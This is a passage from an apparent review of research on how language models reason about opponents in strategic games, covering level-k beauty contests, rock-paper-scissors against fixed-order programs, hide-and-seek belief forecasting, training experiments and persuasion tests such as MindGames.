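A low guess doesn't have to come from deep reasoning. With two players, the lower guess always wins because the target lies below the midpoint between the guesses, so a player can see that 0 can't lose without predicting the opponent's guess. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared models with people in an earlier experiment on this version, in which 36% of game-theory professionals and 10% of students chose 0. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3.5 models never chose 0. But GPT-4o's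 guesses averaged 11.2, which converts to level 3.7, while the professionals' average of 27.7 converts to level 1.5. On this scale, GPT-4o appears to reason far more deeply than the professionals, even though more than a third of them found the solution and it never did. In Kader and Lee's tests, however, o1-preview played the two-player version almost perfectly.

Teo also tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba. The 3-billion-parameter version guessed about 0.9, close to the equilibrium, when Teo ran it with its numbers compressed to four bits, but 44.5 at eight bits. The 32-billion-parameter version guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started at 100 and taken two steps down. On a scale that starts at 50, the same guess falls below level 1.

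### Knowing the opponent's depth and finding it out

In a beauty contest, a player has to judge how deeply the others think and then work out the correct reply. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) separated these two tasks by either telling models the opponent's level or showing them 30 of its past moves. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to level 10.

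Zhang and Sarkar needed games in which each level leads to a different move, and in many games this isn't the case. In a negotiation game that other researchers had used to test K-Level Reasoning, a prompting method that makes a model simulate the levels, a level-2 player can make the same proposal as a level-0 player. In one of the games Zhang and Sarkar used instead, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 if they are exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 if they are exactly 1 below. A level-0 player chooses 70, and higher levels choose 68, 66, 64 and so on. A model could find these moves just by continuing the sequence, so the researchers also built a five-player ring game. Its correct answers are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, and the later ones are hard to guess from the first few.

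The table shows the share of moves that were correct for each of four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a prize of 20 | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When they knew the level, three of the models were right most of the time, at depths well beyond the roughly four levels people reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game in that column, but it was nearly always within one level of the right answer. It tended to count one level too few for the opponent and then reply correctly to the move it expected.

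Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models must infer an opponent's level from past moves. The drop is partly due to the scoring, which counted only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct, even though the past moves contained random variation. In the all-pay auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the clearest set of histories, the paper's formula implies that a level-3 opponent bids 3 about 63% of the time, 4 about 23% and 5 about 9%. The bid counted as correct is 4, which earns 5.0 on average, but a bid of 5 earns 5.9. A player who always made the most profitable bid would be marked correct against only one of the ten opponents, for an accuracy of 10%. The models' accuracy of 10–18% is therefore not a sign of failure, and 78–90% of their bids were within one level of the bid counted as correct.

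The same problem affects the game with numbers from 50 to 70 when the opponent reasons at the deepest level. The official answer is 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which the researchers describe as falling back to the level-0 default. By the researchers' formula, though, 70 is the better choice on average, because it guarantees 70 while 50 earns about 68.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 21% of the trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its choice, and in 10% of the others. The other models showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that thinking about the opponent's beliefs helped, because the models chose when to reason this way and may have done so more often in the easier games.

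Some older models could respond to other players but didn't adjust to them over time. Teo had the Qwen 2.5 models play a public goods game, in which four players each put some of their 20 tokens into a shared pot every round, and each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then give about 0.9 fewer each round as they see others holding back. The 32-billion-parameter model responded to a stated average contribution roughly as people do, but over ten rounds the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also describes six models that used human-like shortcuts in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, but applied them more rigidly than people do. But when Kader and Lee repeated the beauty contest for ten rounds and reported each result, every model's guesses moved towards the equilibrium,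 and the reasoning models generally got there faster.

### Building an opponent of known depth

Repeated games can also test whether a player finds the right depth of reasoning for its opponent. Researchers write opponent programs that reason to a fixed depth, or order. Sohail and colleagues used three such programs for rock-paper-scissors. Each keeps a tally of past moves in which older moves count less, and its order determines how it uses the tally.

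Suppose both sides have mostly been playing rock.

| Program | What it expects from the player | What it tends to play | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Nothing, it follows its own habit | Rock | Paper |
| Order 1 | Rock, the player's habit | Paper | Scissors |
| Order 2 | Paper, to beat the program's habit | Scissors | Rock |

A player who mistakes the order-0 program for an order-1 program will choose scissors and lose to rock. A player who correctly answers the order-2 program with rock looks just like someone who always plays rock. Researchers therefore can't tell much about how deeply a player is reasoning from a single move, and have to look at how the moves change over many rounds.

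### Fitting a rule to a player's choices

To estimate a player's depth, researchers write down several possible rules and check which one best explains the choices. Sohail and colleagues did this for the inspection game, in which an employee should work when the employer inspects and shirk when it doesn't. They compared three learning rules for the employee:

- Reinforcement learning: V ← V + η(R − V)
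- Fictitious play: P ← P + η(N − P)
- Influence play: P ← P + η(N − P) + κ(W − Q)

V is the value of an action and R is the reward it has just earned, so reinforcement learning favors actions that have been rewarded, without predicting what the employer will do. P is the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect, and N is 1 if the employer didn't inspect last time and 0 if it did. W is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 otherwise, and Q is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought it was that the employee would work. The learning rate η and the weight κ determine how much the employer's last action and the employee's own last action change P. When κ is 0, influence play becomes fictitious play.

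Suppose P is 0.5, the employee works and the employer inspects. With η = 0.3, fictitious play lowers P to 0.35, and the employee works again because another inspection looks likely. An influence player reasons that the employer, having just seen the employee work, will now be less likely to inspect. If κ is also 0.3 and Q was 0.2, P rises to 0.59 and the employee shirks. Because the two rules can lead to opposite choices after the same events, a player's choices can reveal which rule it uses.

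For each rule, the researchers estimate the values of η, κ and similar parameters that best fit the choices, allowing for some randomness. They then compare how well the rules predict choices left out of the fitting. The best rule may still be poor, so they also simulate players who follow it and check whether those players behave like the real ones.

The employer in the experiment was a program of this kind. It followed the influence-play rule, with parameters fitted to people's choices in an earlier study.

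### What asking for a prediction changed

Sohail and colleagues tested 2,099 model agents and 251 people across the two games. Each agent is one run of a model, so the large number mostly reflects repeated runs of a few models. The researchers collected the models' choices between August and October 2025. Each inspection game lasted 150 rounds.

Some of the agents received a prompt called Social Chain-of-Thought, which has the model predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. GPT-5 did not receive this prompt, since it already reasons before answering.

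| Player | Payoff per round | Payoff when asked to predict | Best-fitting rule | Best-fitting rule when asked to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Not tested | Influence play | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Influence play | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Reinforcement learning | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | Reinforcement learning | Fictitious play |
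| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | No learning rule | Influence play |

The payoff formula implies that an employee who chose by tossing a coin would earn about 25 points a round. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 with the prompt, and people all earned slightly more, and neither model's payoff differed significantly from people's. Without the prompt, the three models other than GPT-5 earned much less than 25 points because they were easy to exploit. GPT-4.1, for example, worked in only 5% of rounds.

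Gemini 2.0 Flash was very predictable until it was asked to predict the employer's choice. The prompt made it less predictable and raised its earnings, even though most of its predictions were wrong, but it still earned less than it would have by tossing a coin. Of the three models, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so only its improvement could be due largely to good predictions.

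### GPT-5 against deeper opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, people played 40 rounds against each of the three programs, while each model agent faced only one program. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. The models saw the letters J, Q and Z instead of the names of the moves, because language models tend to favour some of those names regardless of the game.

GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every program. It was also the only player to improve as the opponent grew more sophisticated, gaining about 2.3 points per 40 rounds for each additional order of sophistication. People's scores fell by about 1.3 points per order and DeepSeek's by about 9.3. Asking DeepSeek to predict its opponent halved this drop to about 4.6 points but did not significantly change its average score, unlike in the inspection game.

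The researchers then fitted a model called CHASE, which estimates how deeply a player believes the opponent is reasoning in each round. By this measure, GPT-5 settled on the right depth, one above the opponent's, against all three programs. People and DeepSeek did so clearly only against the simplest one. This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted to its opponents, and it counts against the idea that language models in general can't predict a strategic opponent.

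The test conditions favored GPT-5 over people, however. GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds in its prompt and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and no written record. Someone who can't remember the last ten moves will struggle against an order-2 program, no matter how well they understand other minds.

GPT-5's improvement may also be due to differences in the best possible score between programs, rather than to the deeper opponents being easier to understand. An order-2 program that reacts consistently to past moves could be easier to exploit, once a player has found the pattern, than an order-0 program that partly chooses at random. Measuring regret against each program would separate these two explanations.

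### What a fitted rule can and can't show

A rule can fit a player's choices well even if the player did not use that rule to make them. With the prompt, influence play fitted Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices best, which would normally suggest that the model was thinking about the employer's beliefs, but it predicted the employer less accurately than a coin flip would have.

A rule can fit a model's choices better than the alternatives and still describe them poorly. DeepSeek without the prompt worked in 1.4% of rounds. Reinforcement learning fitted those choices best, but simulated players who followed the fitted rule worked in 66% of rounds. For GPT-5, the fitted rule was influence play, and the fit was much better. The simulated players came close to GPT-5's actual payoff and to how often it worked, but they switched between working and shirking in only 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.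 Influence play therefore misses something about how GPT-5 decided when to switch.

The fitted parameters corresponded to behaviour among people, and people with a higher κ switched more often and earned more. The link was weaker and only partial in the model groups, and Sohail and colleagues regard the parameters for those groups as uninterpretable. The runs of one model were so alike that there was little variation to explain.

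The estimates of depth in rock-paper-scissors have similar limits. CHASE showed no dominant belief about the opponent in 45% of rounds, and the researchers left those rounds out of their main analysis of depth. In any group, players who found the right depth more often didn't earn significantly more. Another rule explained GPT-5's choices better than CHASE once the researchers allowed for the number of parameters. That rule also simulates opponents of increasing order but updates its confidence more crudely.

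The researchers did not ask GPT-5 what it believed about the programs, so the beliefs in these results are those of the fitted rule. Asking a model directly can give different results, as it did when Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a later model, to estimate an opponent's belief and got poor estimates.

### Inferring traits and predicting from them

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models can infer a player's traits and predict the player's next move, using records of matches on a Chinese wargaming platform. In one set of questions, the model sees part of a player's past behaviour and must judge whether the player seeks or avoids risk, or prefers short-term or long-term rewards. In the other, the model is given these traits and must choose which of several moves the player is most likely to make next. A mistake in inferring the traits therefore can't affect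 this prediction.

The table averages the published scores over the four traits.

| Player | Inferring traits from past moves | Predicting moves from given traits |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level people | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| Elite-level people | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| General-level people | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9 | 42.0 |

People did about equally well on both tasks, while the models scored 9 to 16 points lower on prediction. Yin and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising patterns in behaviour than at simulating what someone will do. On its face, this result supports Wang and colleagues' distinction between reactive and proactive reasoning better than the word games do.

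But the two scores may not be comparable. If the trait questions had two possible answers and the move questions had four, random guessing would score 50 on traits and 25 on moves. DeepSeek-R1 would then be 7 points above chance at inferring traits and 16 above chance at predicting moves, which would reverse the conclusion. The high human scores don't rule this out, because people who usually know the answer gain little from guessing.

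The trait scores also suggest that the models were biased towards one answer. DeepSeek V3 scored 80 when the player preferred long-term rewards but only 42 when the player preferred short-term ones, which would happen if it tended to answer "long-term" regardless of the evidence.

Knowing the opponent's level was enough for the 2026 models to work out a correct reply in most of Zhang and Sarkar's trials, while the traits in the wargame helped the 2024 and 2025 models much less. The tasks differed as well as the models. In a simple game, the rules and the opponent's level determine its move exactly, whereas a trait like "seeks risk" leaves many moves open, and a player needs to know the wargame well to recognise the risky one. A low prediction score in the wargame could therefore come from not understanding the game as easily as from not understanding the opponent.

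## Turning a prediction into a good move

A correct prediction helps only if the player chooses a move that suits it. In hide-and-seek, this simply means opening box 1 if the seeker expects the coin to be there. Several open models from 2023 and 2024 could predict what an opponent would do but then chose moves that didn't reflect the prediction. Some later models reliably choose a move that fits their prediction, at least in simple games, and lose mainly because the prediction is poor.

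### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues separate the two skills with two formulas. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do. Over T rounds, the loss is

L_literal = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where a₁ to a_T are the opponent's actual moves and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ selects what to compare, which can be the moves themselves or an intention or belief behind them, and D measures how far apart the two sides are. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

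Functional theory of mind is the ability to behave well in response to that agent. Its measure is regret, where rₜ is the payoff the model earns in round t and r*ₜ is the payoff from the best possible play against the same opponent:

Δ_functional = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T

This formula contains no prediction, so a player can score perfectly without making one. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about whether a model adapts to its partner, whatever method it uses.

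A third number, which links the other two, is the regret of an imaginary player who believes the model's predictions and always makes the best reply to them. If the model's real regret is much higher, the model isn't making good use of its predictions. Story tests can't reveal this, because they only measure literal theory of mind. Testers assume that a person who knows where Sally will look would use that knowledge when dealing with her, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody should assume this of a language model.

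A game can only measure functional theory of mind if different opponents require different play. To check this, the researchers propose taking the best reply to one randomly chosen opponent and using it against another. In rock-paper-scissors, if each opponent always repeats a single move, that reply is equally likely to win, tie or lose. Its regret is 0, 1 or 2 respectively, so a player who fails to adapt scores 1 point a round less than the best reply on average. *RevengeBench* (2026), in which a model writes programs to beat a fixed opponent program, checks this more directly by giving the model the opponent's code. If even the code doesn't help, the game can't be used to test whether a model is good at working out its opponent.

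### Rock a hundred times

Riemer and colleagues tested models against these single-move opponents for 100 rounds each. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play therefore scores 1 point a round, and random play averages 0, which is a regret of 1. They asked the model for its move and its prediction in separate prompts.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
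|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy. If the opponent plays rock and the model predicts scissors, its best reply is rock, which ties and scores 1 point less than a win. If the model predicts paper, its best reply is scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less than a win. Acting on a wrong prediction therefore adds 1.5 points of regret on average, and Llama-2 70B Chat was wrong 7.9% of the time, which gives 0.119. The remaining 0.738 of its regret came from not acting on its predictions. With a margin of error of 0.142, its play was barely distinguishable from random.

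These results are for old open models, and the high accuracy may overstate their ability to predict an opponent. The prompt asked the model to continue a record of moves, and after fifty rocks the most likely continuation is another rock. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral directly what the opponent would play, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they asked it to reason first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing. So Mixtral may have been good at continuing a repetitive text without having a forecast it could use to choose a move.

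That can't be the whole explanation, because models also played badly when the prompt included the forecast. Mixtral's regret was still 0.643 a round when it was given its own predictions, 92% of which were correct. Llama-3 70B, a stronger model from 2024, had a regret of 0.238 a round even when the prompt stated the opponent's next move. An extra instruction to maximise its reward reduced this to 0.153. But without the record of past rounds, regret rose to 1.275, worse than random play, although the prompt still stated the opponent's next move. The model seems to have relied on which of its own moves had earned points before, instead of working out a reply.

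Llama-2's play can be defended, since choosing the three moves about equally often is equilibrium play and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues respond that deployed models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs, and that playing it safe against such opponents gives up a lot. The Llama-3 result is a stronger objection to playing it safe, because a player who already knows the opponent's move gains nothing from caution.

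### Later models lose in other ways

The DeepSeek model in the last row of the table is a reasoning model from 2025. It lost even less than the simple learning program, but it would have lost seven times as much if it had followed its stated predictions, so those predictions can't have guided its play. Perhaps, when asked only for a prediction, it reasoned that an opponent who keeps losing must change soon. A prediction from a separate prompt doesn't reliably show what a reasoning model expects while it plays.

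The same model did badly against a tit-for-tat opponent, which reacts to the player's last move. It predicted 38.6% of moves correctly and lost 0.906 a round. It would have lost almost the same amount (0.921) by following its predictions, so this time bad predictions are enough to explain the loss. The simple learning program lost only 0.224 a round.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* reports a similar split for six models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, playing rock-paper-scissors against two rule-based bots. One bot repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats the one it just played. The other repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that loses to the one it just played. The table shows the average point difference between player and bot in a version of the game with unequal payoffs.

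| Player | Bot that repeats after winning | Bot that repeats after losing |
|---|---|---|
| People | +6.3 | +24.7 |
| Average of six models | +14.6 | −15.6 |
| GPT-4o | +36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 | +24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | +18.0 | +13.3 |

The second bot should be easier to beat. If it always follows its rule, a player who has won once can keep winning by repeating the same move, as against an opponent that always plays rock. But a player who expects winners to repeat their moves will lose repeatedly. If the bot has just won with rock, for example, this player expects rock again and plays paper, but the bot switches to scissors. People do tend to repeat a winning move, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been predicting what a typical human would do instead of what this bot would do. The people in the experiment may not have understood the bot any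 better, since their own habit of repeating a winning move happens to beat it.

A wrong idea of the opponent can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and the company MQube Cognition had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model played 50 games against each of five kinds of opponent and could see the ten most recent rounds. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured how the model was classifying its opponent and which move it was likely to make.

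The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. Against an opponent that always defects, the belief reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning, while decisions typically settled at 98%. The model generally chose better when its belief was correct, but it didn't always need a correct belief to choose well. It recognised a random opponent only 26% of the time, yet still gave the best action a probability of 0.87, because defecting is best against a random player and the model defected when in doubt.

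This habit worked badly against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the player's last move. The best reply to it is steady cooperation. Once the model defected, tit-for-tat defected back, and the ten visible rounds filled with mutual defection. The model then increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier in its reasoning.

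The researchers point out that not all of these are errors of inference, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the two opponents look identical. A player can tell them apart only by trying a new action, such as cooperating once and watching what happens next, which means accepting one bad round. Choosing such a test requires predicting how each possible opponent would respond, so good interpretation here depends on proactive reasoning.

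Some newer open models still seem to make poor use of the information they have about an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in matrix games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity word game. They trained simple formulas to decode the model's beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from its internal activations. In four of five tests, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated answers. The best reply to the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. But adding these beliefs to the prompt did not consistently improve the models' play.

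The 95% figure doesn't show that converting beliefs into moves was the main difficulty. The models had to answer the matrix-game prompt with a single letter and no reasoning, and they were biased towards particular letters. Many of the choices also required no belief about the opponent. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points where action A would score 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With independently drawn payoffs, a player has an action that is always better in half of all two-by-two games. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has misread the payoffs, whatever it believes about its opponent.

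### Opponents whose beliefs researchers can look up

Xie and colleagues went further than these studies by building the opponents so that every link from history to payoff had a known right answer. Their game is hide-and-seek with two boxes. Three of the opponent programs follow simple habits, such as repeating a winning choice and changing a losing one. The other three reason about the player at orders 0, 1 and 2, and update their beliefs after each round by fixed Bayesian rules. At any point, the researchers can read off two numbers:

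- b, the probability the program assigns to the model choosing box 1
- q, the probability that the program itself will choose box 1

The researchers then ran three kinds of test. In live play, the model's choices affect what the program does next, and the model is scored only on its payoff. In the fixed-history tests, every model reads the same recorded matches and states q, or b and q. In the third kind, the researchers supply or withhold information, such as the program's current belief. MindGames similarly compares persuasion when mental states are revealed and when they are hidden.

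Forecasts have to be scored separately from payoff, because every forecast above 0.5 for box 1 sends a seeker to that box. Suppose one seeker forecasts 0.51, another forecasts 0.95, and the true probability is 0.6. Both open box 1 and earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round on average. But the first seeker's squared error is (0.51 − 0.6)² = 0.0081, while the second's is (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225, about 15 times as large. Their payoffs would differ only if their choices depended on how far above 0.5 their forecasts were. For example, suppose opening a box deducted 0.3 points and a seeker could sit out a round with no deduction. The first seeker would expect to earn only 0.02 before the deduction, so it would sit out. The second would expect 0.9, open the box and lose 0.1 a round on average.

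In live play, a player who chooses by coin toss averages 0 over a 50-round match, and many models did worse. Against the order-2 program, Qwen2.5 3B averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1, so the larger model was easier to exploit. Google's Gemma 4 made the right choice as hider in only 31% of rounds without reasoning and in 48% with it. Reasoning stopped the program from exploiting Gemma, but Gemma still did no better than a coin toss.

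Xie and colleagues also had models name the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and state the best reply before choosing. With this format, GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 points more per match as hider against the order-2 program (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1), but showed no clear gain as seeker. Against the program that repeats winning choices, Qwen2.5 32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider. That program is easy to beat with a simple routine, because a seeker who has found the coin only needs to alternate boxes. Having to write down a prediction may have led Qwen to abandon a useful routine for a bad theory of its opponent, although the Qwen runs also differed in their prompts and settings.

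### GPT-5.4 could use a belief better than find one

On fixed histories, GPT-5.4 chose moves that fitted its predictions. In an early trial of three ways of asking, all 54 valid answers for each were consistent with the probability it had just stated. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model from 2024, was far less reliable. It named the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 as seeker. A hider should choose the opposite box from the one it predicts and a seeker should choose the same box, so Qwen seems to have favoured the opposite box in both roles.

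The next table shows how GPT-5.4 did at medium reasoning effort with different information about the program.

| Information beyond the history | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program's rules and starting state | 54 | Forecast within 0.001 of the true q in 52 |
| GPT-5.4's own estimate of the program's belief | 54 | Best action in 36 (66.7%) |
| The program's true belief | 54 | Best action in 52 (96.3%) |
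| None, with GPT-5.4 asked for the program's belief | 216 | Mean squared error 0.0272, against 0.0126 for always answering 50% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.4 could carry out the program's calculations, updating its own earlier results round by round. It was weaker at working out what the program believed without knowing its rules. Its typical error was about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for always answering 50%. That constant guess is hard to beat because the programs' beliefs stayed close to 50% on average. GPT-5.4's estimates still contained some information, since it made better choices with them than with beliefs the researchers had taken from other matches.

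The histories contained enough evidence for a better forecast. Given the same rounds, a separate predictor trained on other matches against the same programs forecast q with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. This comparison favors the predictor, because GPT-5.4 had not encountered these programs before. Asking GPT-5.4 for deeper layers of belief, or showing it its earlier answers, did not reliably help.

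The rise from 66.7% to 96.3% is limited evidence that the model can act on beliefs. A program that expects the model to choose box 1 will tend to choose box 1 as seeker and box 2 as hider, so anyone who knows the program's belief can easily make a good forecast. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could use that belief. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches of ten rounds. But the improvement was large compared with the uncertainty, as the true belief cut the expected regret by 0.19 a round, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.27.

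### Training Qwen to play, and training it to forecast

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways to test whether better play brings better forecasts. One method used 9,600 examples of good replies. Against the order-2 program, the version trained to answer with only a move improved from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider, mostly because the program no longer exploited it. Against GPT-5.4, a new opponent, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

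A companion version, trained to write out a strategy and a prediction before its move, also played better, but its forecasts remained poor. Their error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still much higher than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering 50%.

Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked much better, as long as the model also received a description of the opponent. The description included the opponent program's type, settings and starting values, but not its current belief or its rules. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.059. On a new set of matches, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

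Part of that rise may come from the unfamiliar prompt, because the model had never trained without a description. To test this, the researchers continued the training in two ways, either always including the description or leaving it out of half the examples. The mixed training reduced the error without a description from 0.049 to 0.034. The same model's error with a description was 0.009, so most of the gap remained. Forecasts improved for the order-1 and order-2 programs but got worse for the order-0 program, the simplest.

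Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. In one run, it produced the reverse of Llama-2's failure, a model that acted consistently on bad forecasts and lost 4.4 points a match as a result. The reward depended on the accuracy of the forecast and on whether the later steps followed from it. After training, the prediction, the reply and the final move agreed in more than 99% of decisions. But the forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always forecasting 50%, and they tended to go up when the true probability went down. Another run, which rewarded correct predictions and replies, produced a model that scored over 33 points a match in both roles against the program that repeats winning choices. But it scored about 1 point or less against the order-2 program, and −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4.

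Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run could turn out differently. They also never tested the models with improved forecasts in live play, where a model's own choices change the evidence it sees next. A more basic limit is that their game has only two boxes, so a player acting on a belief about the opponent would often pick the same box as a player following a simple habit. They suggest games in which the belief and the habit would lead to different moves.

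### Why GPT-5 looked better

These results seem to conflict with those of Sohail and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 beat people at rock-paper-scissors and scored more against programs that reasoned more deeply. GPT-5.4 is the newer model, so improvements in the models can't explain the difference. The tests differed in several other ways.

| | GPT-5 in rock-paper-scissors | GPT-5.4 on fixed histories |
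|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence | The last 10 rounds of its own 40-round match | 1 to 9 rounds of a recorded match |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Medium |
| Measure | Points won, and a depth of reasoning fitted to its moves | Stated probabilities, compared with the program's own |

Reasoning effort doesn't explain the weak belief reports, because both models used the medium setting. It could affect live play, where Xie and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning. The 9.0-point gain from writing out a prediction first suggests that working through the problem helped, at least in the hider's role. But more reasoning doesn't always help. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B chose correctly as hider against the order-2 program in 47% to 48% of rounds at low, medium and high effort.

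The measure probably explains more. GPT-5 only had to find the right move often enough, which it could do with rough probabilities or by noticing a pattern in the program's replies. If it had been asked for probabilities, its forecasts might have looked as poor as GPT-5.4's. The amount of evidence matters too. For three quarters of each match, GPT-5 could see ten rounds, while GPT-5.4 saw five on average. GPT-5 had also chosen its own moves in those rounds, so it could test how the program reacted, which a reader of a recorded match can't do.

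The programs also differed, since those in rock-paper-scissors only tally past moves, while the order-1 and order-2 programs in hide-and-seek also revise their estimates of how the player learns, so their pattern keeps shifting. The two studies are compatible if GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are both good at finding a profitable reply over many rounds but poor at saying exactly what an opponent believes after a few rounds. Having GPT-5.4 play live matches at medium effort and make a forecast before every move would test this.

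### When the opponent doesn't wait

None of these games limits how long the model can think. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models in STAR, a wargame in which two armies fight on a map that each side sees only partly. In one version the players take turns without a time limit, and in the other the battle continues while they think.

| Model | Win rate, taking turns | Win rate, real time |
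|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

The turn-based and real-time games had different sets of opponents, so the fairest comparison is between the thinking and instruct versions of the same model. The thinking version won more often when players took turns, and the instruct version won more often in real time, probably mainly because it took more actions. Qwen's instruct version averaged 492 actions a game and its thinking version 95. Even a good prediction of the enemy's next move is useless if it comes after the enemy has moved. Speed also depends on the computers running the model, and Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success in real time partly to fast hosting.

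## Planning to change what someone believes

A player who predicts an opponent's plan can respond to it, but to change the plan, the player usually has to change what the opponent believes or wants. Planning theory of mind is the ability to plan such a change using a model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

Ho and colleagues, who set out the idea, illustrate it with their food truck. Grace wants Harold to find the truck in the south lot, but she doesn't want their officemate Luke to learn where it is, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes there and finds the truck. Grace couldn't have learned to do this by watching people go to lunch, because T-shirts normally have nothing to do with food trucks. She had to work out what each man wanted and what the new belief would make him do. Wu,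 Schulz and Saxe add in *How to Change a Mind* that making someone act requires instilling both the right belief and the right desire, while removing either is enough to stop them.

A persuader can use rhetoric without knowing anything about the listener, because a confident tone, a familiar argument or a stream of statistics can move many people whatever they believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that much AI persuasion is of this kind. Giving models information about the people they were talking to, such as their starting attitude and their reasons for it, made the models only slightly more persuasive, while larger models and further training produced bigger gains. Across 91,000 conversations, the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable claims the models made.

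A model can be good at persuading people without being good at working out what they think, so a test of planning theory of mind needs a listener who can't be swayed by rhetoric.

### One round of MindGames

Moore, Cooper and colleagues built such a listener for the persuasion game MindGames in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which may raise, lower or not affect each of three attributes. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters and wins if the target ends up choosing the persuader's proposal.

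The target is a program, which the researchers call a rational bot. It scores each proposal by adding up the effects it knows about:

U(proposal) = Σ (value of attribute × known effect on attribute)

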